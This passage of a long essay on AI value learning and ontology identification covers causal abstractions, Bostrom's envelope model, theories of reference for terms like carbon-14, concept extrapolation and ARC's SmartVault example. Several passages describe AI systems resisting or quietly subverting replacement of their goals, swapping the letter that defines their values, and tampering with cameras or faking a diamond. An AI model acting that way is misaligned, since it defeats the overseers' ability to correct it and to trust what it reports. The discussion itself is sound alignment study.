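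Exact transformations can also be chained. If the record is exact for the atomic model, and the atomic model is exact for a nuclear one, then the record is exact for the nuclear model. A goal can therefore pass through any number of exact transformations without the blurring that occurs when de Blanc's corridor agent translates its goal repeatedly.

But the definition applies only when one already has two models and a translation between them. It doesn't provide the prior over multi-level maps that Yudkowsky wanted, and it can't always identify the right translation. In the sealed-box example, where the agent's model treats a diamond and its glass copy identically, a translation that swaps them passes the test as well as the correct one does.

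### When a coarse goal becomes ambiguous

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains an example of a coarse concept that fails the test. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). In a simplified model, each is either low (0) or high (1). The probability of a bad outcome, such as heart disease, is 90 percent if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 10 percent in all other cases:

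| LDL | HDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10% |

The two middle rows have the same total but very different risks. A model that contains only total cholesterol has to assign the same probability of disease to everyone with a total of 1. If half of those people have high LDL and half have high HDL, it will assign 50 percent, which is wrong for all of them. *Neural Causal Abstractions* adds that real studies of total cholesterol often have conflicting results.

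Suppose that designers who know only about total cholesterol give an agent the goal of lowering it, and that a patient has high levels of both LDL and HDL. The agent can bring the total from 2 to 1 by removing the LDL, which leaves the patient's risk at 10 percent, or by removing the HDL, which raises the risk to 90 percent. Both actions achieve the goal equally well, so the agent will choose whichever takes less effort. The term "total cholesterol" still has a precise referent in the new model, and the agent can measure it perfectly, but the goal no longer determines whether the agent helps or harms the patient.

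The coarse concept may have worked well when the designers chose it. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires anyone who builds a coarse model to specify how its interventions will be carried out in the fine one. If doctors change total cholesterol only by prescribing a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, the coarse model can be fairly accurate. If they may use any diet, the error can be larger. A goal can therefore fail when an agent discovers a new way to act, such as a drug that removes only HDL, even if the agent's understanding of cholesterol hasn't changed. An agent that searches for the easiest method is likely to use one its designers didn't have in mind.

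One can protect the coarse model by redefining what counts as changing total cholesterol. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines a rule under which an action is an intervention on total cholesterol alone only if it leaves the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease unchanged. The drug that removes HDL breaks that relation, so it counts as an intervention on both total cholesterol and heart disease, and no longer as evidence against the coarse model. That may be reasonable for a scientist deciding what the model covers, but it doesn't stop an agent from using the drug, which still lowers total cholesterol.

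The designers could still use the test as a warning. Before the agent acts, a program with access to both models could compare the ways of achieving a coarse goal and report any that lead to different results in the fine model. For the cholesterol goal, it would report that the two ways of reaching a total of 1 carry disease risks of 10 and 90 percent. But the program would need a way to identify disease risk as a difference that matters. The two ways also differ in many details that nobody cares about, such as which molecules remain in the blood, and a program that reported all of those would never let the agent act.

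## Postponing the goal until the concepts exist

A designer can start with something simpler and postpone the detailed goal until the system has the concepts for it. Bostrom points out that people acquire many of their values this way. Someone who loves another person cares about that person's well-being, but human DNA doesn't contain the concepts of a person or well-being. It contains instructions for building a brain that will form these concepts over several years. It must also provide some mechanism that attaches values to them and not to other concepts the brain learns, such as flowerpots or corkscrews.

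A newly hatched chick is a simpler case, because it becomes attached to a suitable moving object it sees on its first day, usually its mother. Its genes don't have to describe the mother, only a kind of movement that a new chick can already detect. Bostrom doubts that engineers could copy the human mechanism, which evolution fitted to human brains. An artificial substitute would need careful timing, because a machine might disable the mechanism before acquiring the right values, or leave it running until other values had overwritten them. Every method of postponing a machine's goal also needs a counterpart to the chick's sense of movement that the designers can write in terms the system has at the start.

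### A temporary goal

One such method, which Bostrom calls *motivational scaffolding*, is to give a seed AI a simple interim goal and replace it later. Designers might start by having the system predict camera images, a goal they can define in terms of sensor readings. Once the system had good concepts of people and happiness, they would write a new goal using those concepts and delete the old one.

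The interim goal is a final goal, so the system has a reason to resist losing it. Petersen discusses a human parallel that the philosopher Sharon Street developed from an example by Derek Parfit. In it, Hortense cares about her pain at all times except on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. She therefore has to plot against her later self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A system that expects its programmers to replace its goal is in a similar position, and Bostrom warns that it might resist openly or subvert the change quietly.

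He suggests limiting the system's abilities until the final goal is in place. Its designers would keep it at a level where it can represent the values they want but isn't dangerous, perhaps by holding back its capacity for strategy and scheming more than its other abilities. They could also choose an interim goal that makes the system cooperate, such as accepting the programmers' guidance, even when they replace its goals, and developing an architecture they can understand.

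A cooperative goal needs richer concepts than a goal about camera images. For the goal "accept the programmers' guidance", the designers have to define "programmers" and "guidance" in the early system's ontology. If the system later changes how it stores information about people, it could lose track of whose guidance to accept just when the designers need to replace its goal. Limiting the system's abilities avoids this problem because the designers can overwrite the goal from outside, whatever its concepts or goals, but they have to judge its abilities correctly.

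Another option is to make the system indifferent to the replacement. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out when an agent has a motive to manipulate the learning of its own future values, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has none. One way to produce indifference is compensation. Suppose a system expects a utility of 100 if it keeps its goal and, by the same measure, 20 if its programmers replace that goal. If the replacement also brings a credit of 80, the system gains nothing by interfering, but it also has no reason to keep the replacement procedure working.

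Even a willing system may be hard to reprogram. Designers can build whatever structures they like into a seed AI, but a system with human-level concepts may have an architecture that nobody can read. They would then have to find "happiness" in a model they didn't design, which is the ontology identification problem again. Bostrom therefore wants the interim goal to favour a readable architecture. He admits it is unclear how to instil that goal, or how even a perfectly motivated seed AI would design a better architecture than its programmers could.

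*Superintelligence 20* mentions a way to avoid searching for where a system stores the goal's terms. If the system understood human concepts and aimed to answer questions, its designers could ask it in ordinary language which action would best further the goal. The guide cautions that this is not necessarily safe, and the designers would still have to make the system aim to answer questions as people mean them.

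### A fixed goal with unknown content

In *value learning*, the system keeps the same final goal but starts out knowing little about what it requires. Petersen argues that a system has to learn any complex final goal, because even "make paperclips" leaves too many details open for programmers to settle beforehand. People seem to do something similar. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we can say that he has a new final goal, or that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it. Petersen sees no sharp line between these descriptions, because happiness is too vague a goal to guide anyone until they specify it further.

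Bostrom illustrates value learning with an envelope. Someone writes down a set of values and seals them in the envelope, and the AI's final goal is to realize those values as far as possible. Before opening the envelope, the AI can infer from other human writing that the values are more likely to concern injustice and suffering than covering lakes with plastic bags.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a formal rule for such an agent. It replaces the sum of rewards in Hutter's framework with an average over candidate utility functions. If *h* is a complete record of the agent's actions and observations, past and future, the agent's choice of action in cycle *k* is

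$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_h P_1(h \mid h_{<k}\, y_k) \sum_U U(h)\, P_2(U \mid h)$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability of the record, given what has happened so far and the action $y_k$. $P_2$ is the weight of each candidate *U*, given the whole record. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that these are the weights the agent would have if that future happened, so the agent takes into account what it would learn on the way.

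Bostrom's version assigns utilities to possible worlds instead of records:

$$y = \arg\max_y \sum_w P(w \mid E, y) \sum_U U(w)\, P(\mathcal{V}(U) \mid w)$$

*E* is the agent's evidence, and $\mathcal{V}(U)$ is the claim that *U* meets the *value criterion*, the standard that picks out the right utility function. For the envelope, the criterion is "*U* represents the values described in the letter". The agent calculates the expected utility of an action as follows:

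1. It estimates how probable each world is if it takes the action.
2. For each world, it estimates the probability that each candidate meets the criterion.
3. It multiplies this probability by the score that the candidate gives the world, and adds up the results.
4. It averages these totals over all the worlds, using the probabilities from step 1.

The agent repeats this for every action and picks the best one. Bostrom calls the procedure wildly intractable and offers it only as an ideal to approximate.

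Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the letter contains the goal "make diamonds" and a 40 percent chance that it contains "protect the forest". It can burn the forest for carbon, leave it alone, or read the letter before acting, which lowers its score by 10 points. In each possible world, the goal in the letter has weight 1 and the other has weight 0.

| Action | Score if the goal is diamonds | Score if the goal is the forest | Expected score |
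|---|---|---|---|
| Burn the forest now | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Leave the forest alone | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Read the letter, then act on it | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The AI reads the letter. It would burn the forest without reading only if it were more than 90 percent sure that the goal was diamonds. Bostrom expects similar reasoning to stop a value learner from turning the planet into computers, provided it thinks the letter is likely enough to concern human welfare. This protection would fail if the AI became confident of the wrong goal.

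The choice also depends on the scale used to score outcomes under each candidate. If the diamond candidate scored the same outcomes from 0 to 10,000, burning the forest would have an expected score of 6,000 and reading the letter 5,436. The AI would burn the forest, although its beliefs about the letter hadn't changed. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, discussed this problem in a 2015 account of value learning and considered two alternatives to averaging. Candidates could vote on actions in proportion to their probability, but this goes wrong if most of the probability is on bad goals. Or the AI could accept only plans that score at least as high as shutting down under every candidate. In this example, that rule prevents the AI from burning the forest, but it also forbids reading the letter, which scores 10 points lower than doing nothing if the goal is the forest.

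### The criterion needs a referent

An AI with this goal might do better by replacing the letter. If "the values in the envelope" means whatever the envelope contains at the end, the AI can insert a goal that is certain to be met, such as Bostrom's example that for every integer there should be a larger one. The swap would score 100, while reading the original would score 90. Bostrom concludes that the goal must refer to the letter at a particular time. The swap is then worth only 40, because it leaves the forest standing but produces no diamonds. But the designers must also define time, and if they define it by the movements of a clock, the AI might try to change the time by moving the hands.

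Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, calls the general danger "thinkful wishing". This is the reverse of wishful thinking, because people adjust their desires to fit their beliefs, like someone who decides that the grapes out of reach were never worth having. A value learner has a similar incentive to favour utility functions that are easy to satisfy. Petersen reports that Everitt and Hutter found this incentive in 2016 in a system that learns its utility function from rewards. They proposed a fix but worried about how generally it would apply.

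Petersen also notes that the system's real final goal seems to be the value criterion. Bostrom accepts that the goal is fixed and that learning changes only the AI's beliefs about it. The designers therefore have to write the criterion in the seed AI's own terms, and those terms can stop referring to anything, as "carbon" did. Suppose the criterion identifies the envelope by an object number in the early model, and the system later reorganizes its memory. If nothing in the new model counts as the envelope, no candidate meets the criterion in any likely world, so every weight in those worlds is zero and they don't affect the choice between actions. The system would choose actions for their effects in unlikely worlds where the old number still applied, much as AIXI-atomic worked for the giant computer's universe.

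Value learning makes the designers' task smaller, because an envelope containing a description of the values is much easier to find in a world-model than happiness is. But Bostrom considered it an open question how to keep a final value essentially unchanged while the framework that represents it goes through the equivalent of scientific revolutions.

The list of possible worlds raises the same difficulty. Bostrom notes that nineteenth-century scientists who based such a list on their physics would probably have left out curved space. He would like the AI to have an open-ended ontology that it could extend with the principles people use to decide whether to recognize a new kind of possibility, but he doesn't say how to build one.

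### What could replace the envelope

Nobody has a written description of human values, so the criterion for an AI's goal has to refer to something else, such as what people say. In a 2001 proposal by Yudkowsky, the AI's goal is to bring about a property *F*. At first it knows only that programmers who talk about "friendliness" are probably trying to tell it about *F*. If they told it that misleading them is unfriendly, it would treat this as very probable but open to correction. It would also allow for errors in their statements, including typos.

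*Superintelligence 21*, a later guide for the same reading group, explains how this differs from learning by reward. A reward learner might want to hear its owner say "friendly" as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something hidden, and tricking the owner into saying it would make that evidence less reliable. A commenter objected that "whatever makes the owner say it" fits the training examples as well as the intended concept does. A reply pointed out that when the owner calls something "friendly", that makes it a training example but doesn't make it an instance of what the AI cares about. This answers the objection only if the AI already treats the word as evidence of *F*, so the designers have to build that relation into the criterion.

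Another idea, which Bostrom calls the "Hail Mary", is to have the AI do what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want. He hopes that such minds have a distinctive structure, so that a program could detect them in the AI's world-model and extract their preferences. But the programmers may have to write the detector before they know how the AI will represent anything.

Christiano proposed an almost entirely mathematical criterion. Researchers would record extensive data on how one person's brain responds to inputs, and define a model of that brain as the simplest one that fits the data. The criterion is the utility function that this model would produce if it had an ideal computer and as much time as it needed. Nobody has to run the model, because the AI can reason about what the definition implies.

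Numbers and programs keep their meaning when the AI's model of physics changes, so this criterion is less exposed to ontological shifts than an envelope is. But it relies on the simplest model being an emulation of the person, and Bostrom says only that this might be true. The simulated person would also have to write a utility function for a world-model they might never have seen. They would then have to work out how to find diamonds in that model, though they would have far more computing power to do it.

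The AI could also infer values from behaviour. Taylor considered this in 2015 for a *value-learning sovereign*, an AI that acts on its own understanding of human values instead of waiting for orders. She thought it was useful to work out how one might function, but not necessarily a good idea to build one. In her example, a person steers a vacuum cleaner along ten squares, and the AI sees the person's commands and whether each square is clean. With enough of these observations, it should learn roughly what the person wants.

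Taylor points out that standard methods assume the person thinks in the AI's ontology. If the person makes a mistake because they don't know quantum physics, the AI has to either conclude that they wanted the result or explain the mistake with a model of human error. A good enough model of human error would probably have to include the person's ontology anyway.

Taylor therefore prefers to have the AI infer the person's ontology and utility function together, then translate the utility function into its own ontology. She mentions de Blanc's method as one way, but her AI would need a far more reliable translation than an agent in a corridor. The AI would have to recognize concepts such as human autonomy, which are harder to find than diamonds and may not help it predict anything. The translation would also have to be right about nearly every possible future, because the AI searches for the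 highest score and might choose a terrible future that the translation had wrongly rated as good. Taylor concludes that none of her models would do anything useful with superhuman intelligence.

A commenter on her account thought a special solution to ontology identification had little point because any credible method of inferring people's goals would also solve that problem, though neither of them had such a method.

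### Asking the programmers

Yudkowsky proposes that an agent ask its programmers when it can't tell what its goal refers to. Designers could then specify the goal without foreseeing how its terms will change, but they must give the agent a way to notice when it should ask and a way to find the programmers.

An agent can easily notice a problem if a search of its world-model finds no diamonds or two kinds of candidate, but this is harder if the search finds only one kind and it is wrong. For example, an agent might represent carbon atoms only in its laboratory experiments and store each large diamond as a single record. A search for carbon atoms would then miss the large diamonds, and the agent would have no reason to ask about them.

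Trying to identify the programmers can lead to a regress. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms, but whose new model of the world contains only quantum fields. It needs to ask the programmers what "programmer" means in the new model, but it can't identify them until it knows.

He suggests that the AI may be able to locate its programmers more easily than most things, because they are the agents that caused its code. It can read that code directly from memory, whatever physics its world-model uses. If that model is made of causes and effects, the AI could trace the code's causes back to the people who wrote it.

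But code has many causes, and the word "agents" excludes the power supply but not the managers who commissioned the work or the strangers who wrote the software libraries. The AI must also be able to recognize an agent in its new model, and Bostrom's hope that superintelligences have a distinctive structure doesn't obviously extend to people. A seed AI rewrites itself, so the nearest agent that caused its present code may be an earlier version of itself. As with the letter, the designers would have to refer to the code at a particular time, before the AI first changed it.

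Once the AI has found its programmers, it has to ask them something they can understand. Taylor describes a similar problem with showing people an AI's plans. If the AI predicts a plan's results in the person's ontology, it may leave out whatever that ontology doesn't cover. A plan that relies on nanotechnology, for example, might appear to do almost nothing. If the AI predicts the results in its own ontology and then translates them, the forecast is probably more accurate, but the person has to trust the translation. The same problem arises when the AI asks what "diamond" should now mean. The programmers can decide whether a new structure counts only if the AI describes it in terms they know, and a poor translation could omit the detail that would have changed their answer.

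## Deciding what an old term covers after it splits

If a diamond maximizer asks its programmers what "diamond" should mean in its new world-model, they may fully understand the question and still not know the answer, because the old term can fit two things that nobody had told apart when the programmers wrote the goal.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

For example, a diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons discovers carbon-14, whose atoms have eight neutrons instead of the usual six but form the same chemical bonds. Yudkowsky asks whether these atoms count as carbon. His own definition would include them, but only someone who had heard of neutrons could have written it.

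Whether carbon-14 counts hardly matters for natural diamonds, which contain practically none, but it could greatly affect what the agent does. Neutrons can turn nitrogen into carbon-14, as happens in the upper atmosphere. The agent could use this process to make raw material for diamonds from the nitrogen in the air, but only if carbon-14 counts.

Learning more physics doesn't settle whether an agent should value carbon-14. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. When an atom deep inside a diamond decays, its four neighbours are each left with only three carbon neighbours, so all five atoms stop counting as diamond. This gives an agent that values carbon-14 a reason to prefer ordinary carbon, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should value carbon-14 before it decays.

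Yudkowsky compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that other animals have some of them. A chimpanzee's brain is built much like ours, and it can feel empathy and plan the means to an end. But its frontal cortex is smaller, and it has no language in which phrases nest inside other phrases. People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would settle that disagreement, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how large the frontal cortex has to be.

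He concludes that rebinding a utility function can mean deciding a question of value, and that the considerations may be arbitrarily complicated. He suggests separating out the more technical questions of how an agent would redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only kind, how it could make sure that its goal covers at least carbon-12, and how it could recognize doubtful cases and ask about them. Answering these would not require deciding whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

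*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, objects that people who write about this problem usually choose examples with fairly obvious answers. Whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as diamond may be one such example, since it would scratch glass like any other. But how much that matters depends on why someone wants diamonds. A toolmaker could accept carbon-14, but someone building a monument to last a million years could not, because it decays. The designers can use their reasons for wanting diamond to decide whether carbon-14 counts, but the agent has no such reasons because diamond is its final goal.

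### Theories of reference

The designers wouldn't need to make a value judgement if the word "carbon" had always referred to just one of the two candidates. Philosophers have several theories of how a term gets its referent, and one can apply them to carbon-14 and to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off.

On one view, each term has a description, which is a set of conditions, and refers to whatever meets them. Putnam (1973), who attacked this view, suggested that it goes back to ancient and medieval philosophers. Carbon-14 meets the condition "forms four bonds", but not "weighs about twelve times as much as hydrogen". A nineteenth-century chemist could have listed both, so on this view, whether the chemist's term "carbon" covers carbon-14 depends on which conditions the chemist wrote down. Nothing meets the description of phlogiston, so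 that word refers to nothing.

Saul Kripke and Putnam held that a term gets its referent from its history. People introduce a word such as "gold" for some samples, and from then on it refers to everything of the same kind, even if they are wrong about what gold is like. This suits an agent whose theories change, and it resembles Soares's idea of going back to the original video of a stone. But things can be of the same kind in different ways. Carbon-14 is the same element as the carbon in the samples but a different isotope, and pointing at a stone doesn't settle whether the element or the isotope matters. It is also uncertain whether "phlogiston" refers to anything. If chemists used the word for whatever makes things burn, they may have been referring to oxygen, which burning things take in, but if they meant a substance that leaves the wood, the word refers to nothing.

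*How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), by the philosopher David Lewis, uses a whole theory as the description. Write the theory as one long sentence and replace each new term with a variable. Any set of things that makes the sentence true is a *realization* of the theory. With "carbon" as the only new term, the definition would be

$$\text{carbon} = \text{the one } x \text{ such that } T[x]$$

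where $T[x]$ is the theory with *x* in place of "carbon". If there is no realization, the term names nothing, and Lewis gives phlogiston as his example. He holds that it also names nothing if there are several, because any choice between them would be arbitrary.

Early atomic theory included the claims that atoms have no parts and that all atoms of an element weigh the same. No real atoms fit both claims, so on a strict reading "carbon" would refer to nothing, just like "phlogiston". Lewis suggests that a term might instead name whatever comes nearest to realizing the theory, if it comes near enough. We could find it by weakening the theory slightly to make it true. If we drop both false claims, "carbon" can cover every atom with six protons, but if we drop only the claim that atoms have no parts, it has to be a single isotope, presumably carbon-12. A theory weak enough to allow both readings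 has two realizations, and under Lewis's rule a term with more than one realization names nothing. A diamond maximizer that followed this rule strictly would lose its goal because "carbon" could mean either one.

Lewis also notes that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none. Designers face the same trade-off when they write a description of something for a program to find.

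In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) regards this kind of imprecision as harmless. One of his examples is "belief". Some models of the mind suggest that no mental state has the internal structure people usually ascribe to beliefs. If they are right, it is unclear whether beliefs exist. Psychologists can continue their experiments without settling this, but a machine whose goal was to make people's beliefs true would have billions of beliefs to work on if they exist and nothing to work on if they don't.

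Another philosopher, Hartry Field, accepted that a term may have no single referent. *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) is his paper on the subject, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his example of "mass". After Einstein, physicists could distinguish an object's proper mass $m_0$, which is the same at any speed, from its relativistic mass:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

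The relativistic mass and proper mass of an airliner in flight differ by less than one part in a trillion, but at 87 percent of the speed of light, an object's relativistic mass is about twice its proper mass. Field argued that when Newton's followers wrote "mass", they partially referred to both quantities and determinately to neither. Similarly, "carbon" might have partially referred to all atoms with six protons and partially to carbon-12. "Diamond contains carbon" is true on both readings, but "this carbon-14 crystal is a diamond" is true only on the first. "Phlogiston" doesn't refer even partially, because there are no good candidates for what it could refer to.

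| Theory | Is carbon-14 carbon? | What does "phlogiston" refer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Depends on whether the description includes weight | Nothing |
| Causal history | Depends on what counts as the same kind | Nothing, or perhaps oxygen |
| Nearest realization | Depends on which false claims we drop | Nothing |
| Partial reference | There is no definite answer | Nothing |

These theories can still rule out some candidates. Silicon, for example, is a different element from the samples and fits the old theory of carbon much less well than carbon-14 does. But none of them settles whether carbon-14 counts. Even if a historian proved that chemists had meant only carbon-12, the designers could reasonably reply that they want carbon-14 diamonds as well. The old meaning of a word is evidence of what people wanted, but they may find that they want something it didn't cover.

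Pärnpuu considers letting the agent choose the candidate that explains the most in a given situation. This would favour counting protons in chemistry and distinguishing isotopes in a nuclear reactor, so the goal could change with the task. He adds that the agent would need complete knowledge of its environment to compare the candidates properly.

### Rescuing a value or giving it up

People who learn that happiness consists of neurons firing may wonder whether it still matters. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argues that if something we value, X, turns out to consist of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. He named the principle after "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new theory must still account for familiar observations such as sunrise.

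Yudkowsky asks us to imagine people who value warmth in the world for its own sake. They learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and when they picture moving particles they feel no warmth. Some conclude that heat doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replies that they have made a hidden value judgement, that only heat without parts is worth having. Physics doesn't support that judgement. Warm water is still warm, just as socks still exist although they consist of threads.

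One could consistently stop caring about warmth, or consistently care about particles in motion instead, so trying to be consistent can't help a confused person choose between the two. Yudkowsky appeals to intuition. He thinks it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

That is a good reason not to give up on everything, but it isn't enough to choose between translations. Yudkowsky imagines that the same people had always valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. They might decide to value two kinds of warmth, or they might change their minds about valuing one of them. His appeal also works only on someone who is confused. A diamond maximizer whose counter returns zero for every quantum world is already consistent and has no reason to change its goal, so its designers would have to program the rescue in advance.

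A term that turns out to refer to nothing needs different treatment. Suppose these people had come to believe that what makes warmth good is caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought carried heat. Caloric doesn't exist, and the closest thing to it might be electricity. Yudkowsky would go back to the feelings about warmth that led people to value caloric and attach those to real heat, rather than transfer the value to electricity. He gives similar advice to someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants and then loses their faith. But a machine with "caloric" in its utility function may have no earlier feelings to go back to. Pärnpuu gives the example of a machine whose goal is to find his sister, when he doesn't have one. That machine would have to ask whoever wrote the goal what they wanted.

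Going back can also discard beliefs worth keeping. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology helped produce opposition to slavery. If people gave up every moral belief that grew out of a factual mistake, they might lose not only the belief in souls but also the belief that all sapient beings have rights. He leaves open which beliefs to preserve.

Wei Dai is less sure that a rescue is always possible. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, he observes that our everyday models divide the world into the self, other people and dumb matter, and that our values seem to depend on this division. We keep these models and add rules of thumb for using physics when we need it, so nobody has to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. Dai thinks this is clever but doubts that it will work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. One commenter imagined someone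 who wants everybody's views to carry equal weight. That person would have to decide whether someone who makes a thousand copies of herself gets a thousand votes.

Dai thinks there may be no principled translation, because evolution put our models of the world together piece by piece. Many people would reject an arbitrary translation, so he thinks existential despair could be legitimate if there is no principled one.

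An arbitrary translation is not always worse than none, although this argument assumes it is. A voting age of 18 is somewhat arbitrary, but few people conclude that nobody should vote. Arbitrariness matters more when the possible rules lead to very different results, such as one vote or a thousand. So Dai's worry is most serious for the self and for pain, where the possible translations may differ greatly, and least serious for warmth, the example Yudkowsky uses to make his principle plausible.

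Dai also disputes LessWrong's example of a human ontological crisis, a believer's loss of faith. He argues that a world without gods is only a special case of the old model, with the number of gods set to zero. A commenter replied that someone who had put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else would now care only about things they used to ignore. Dai doubted that anyone has such preferences, but the reply shows that a small change in a world-model can make a large difference to a goal.

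### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong proposes that the AI work out several possible successors to an old concept, so that nobody has to commit to one too early. Filan interviewed him about the idea in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, when Armstrong was working on it at a company called Aligned AI. Armstrong calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering", and extending those concepts to the new situation "concept extrapolation". Extrapolation is easy for a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, and much harder when the ontology changes.

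Some concepts have one clear successor, but according to Armstrong, temperature has two: the quantity that physicists define in terms of energy and entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Yudkowsky avoids choosing between them by stipulating that his imaginary people want the outside world to be warm. People who had never thought about the difference would have to choose.

Armstrong's group built a benchmark from pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have "sad". A system can earn its reward by recognizing the expression or by reading the word. Armstrong then imagines that the system learns to change the text, so it can produce an unsmiling face marked "happy". Its old concept no longer determines whether this deserves a reward. The task is to notice that the two features have separated and to generate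 several candidates for what the reward was about.

He gives a simpler version with handwritten digits. Each picture has one digit above another, and the only labelled pictures show either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". A rule based on the top digit fits every label, and so does a rule based on the bottom digit. The two rules give different labels whenever the digits differ. In a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, a system that learned to label by the bottom digit when its designers meant the top digit would be right only half the time.

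A system could also use hundreds of other features, such as the upper left curve of a zero. Armstrong found that unlabelled pictures help narrow these down. If the system sees many pictures with two different digits, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit", but if it sees pictures in which the left and right halves of a digit don't match, it needs other candidates. This keeps the list manageable, but the system may leave out a distinction that has not yet appeared in its data. A diamond maximizer that had never encountered carbon-14 would have no reason to list it separately.

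Armstrong believes that the hypothesis people want will often be among those that best fit the training data. For a system trained on videos of happy people, the best fit is the hypothesis that videos are what matters. But he expects "actual people being happy" to fit far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, designers could rule out the hypothesis about videos and pick the next one. He says he has not proved this and that it is mainly a question for experiments.

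He also cites the sentence "all men are created equal", which led fairly directly to votes for women, although its writers had not intended this. He considers this a successful extrapolation, but we judge it by values that it helped to produce, and the writers might have judged it differently. The example therefore shows that people can extend a concept a long way, but not that there is a neutral way to tell when they have done it correctly.

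Once a system has a list of candidates, it can act cautiously or ask. Suppose a diamond maximizer doesn't know whether carbon-14 counts. It can make diamonds from graphite, or turn nitrogen into carbon-14 and use that. Asking first costs ten tonnes of production, after which it carries out the better plan. The numbers are invented:

| Plan | If carbon-14 counts | If it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
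| Use graphite | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Use nitrogen | 150 tonnes | 0 tonnes |
| Ask, then act | 140 tonnes | 90 tonnes |

An agent that wants the best worst case uses graphite and never asks, because asking could leave it with 90 tonnes. An agent that wants the highest average asks if it thinks the chance that carbon-14 counts is between 20 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, it starts using the nitrogen without asking. The worst-case rule therefore protects the air, but the designers never get to say that they would have liked the other diamonds too. The rule can also leave the agent unable to choose a plan if the list contains a strange candidate, such as "only diamonds from mines count", under which every plan scores zero.

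### A procedure for designers

A designer could combine these ideas as follows.

1. *Detect the split.* The agent reports when a search of its model finds two kinds of thing that fit the old term, or when two features that always went together separate. It should also report when it finds nothing, so that someone can ask what the empty term was for.

2. *List the candidates.* The list should include different ways of extending the term, such as "every atom with six protons" and "carbon-12 only". Theories of reference can help to remove poor candidates, but the agent should not remove a candidate merely because it scores badly, since that would give it a reason to keep whichever goal was easiest to achieve.

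3. *Compare their recommendations.* If every candidate favours the same plan, the agent can go ahead. A diamond maximizer that has only graphite to work with doesn't need to know whether carbon-14 counts. This avoids questions about differences that don't affect any decision. The agent has to repeat the comparison whenever it discovers a new way to act, such as turning nitrogen into carbon.

4. *Decide who rules.* If the candidates recommend different plans, a person has to choose, provided that the agent can still identify the people it should ask. The designers are well placed to rule on carbon-14 because they know why they wanted diamonds. They have no such authority over who counts as a person, and those whom the old concept left out may have no say. Yudkowsky suggests, for one such choice about values, letting a single person look at the results and decide. He also gives the objection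 that an ancient Greek in that role might have rejected our future because it placed so little value on a glorious death in battle. The designers can reduce this danger by allowing others to appeal against a ruling, and by limiting the agent to actions it can undo until the appeal is over.

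## Finding human concepts inside a model that learned its own

Before anyone can decide whether carbon-14 counts, something has to find the two kinds of carbon in the agent's world-model. In 2015, Yudkowsky and Soares could still imagine designers choosing the form of that model and writing a search program to suit it. Today's systems are neural networks. Their engineers choose the arrangement of the units and the training data, and then *gradient descent* sets the network's millions or billions of numbers by making many small adjustments to reduce its errors. If the network represents diamonds, it does so in some unlabeled part of its activity that nobody chose.

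The Alignment Research Center (ARC) report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) restated ontology identification for systems of this kind. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### The guarded diamond

The report describes a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery too complicated for its owners to operate, so an AI operates it for them. The AI's main part is a *predictor*, a network that takes a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program looks for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

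The search may find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. Soares's agent, which held a photograph of smiling faces in front of its camera, had the same flaw. But if a predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond after a theft, its computation probably contains the information that someone will tamper with the camera, even though the video doesn't show it.

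Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter's answers accurately reflected what the predictor had computed, people could reject any plan for which the answer was "no", even one they didn't understand.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

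The reporter has to learn from questions that people can answer. The designers could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and have people label the results. They would then hope the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger AI does something people can't follow.

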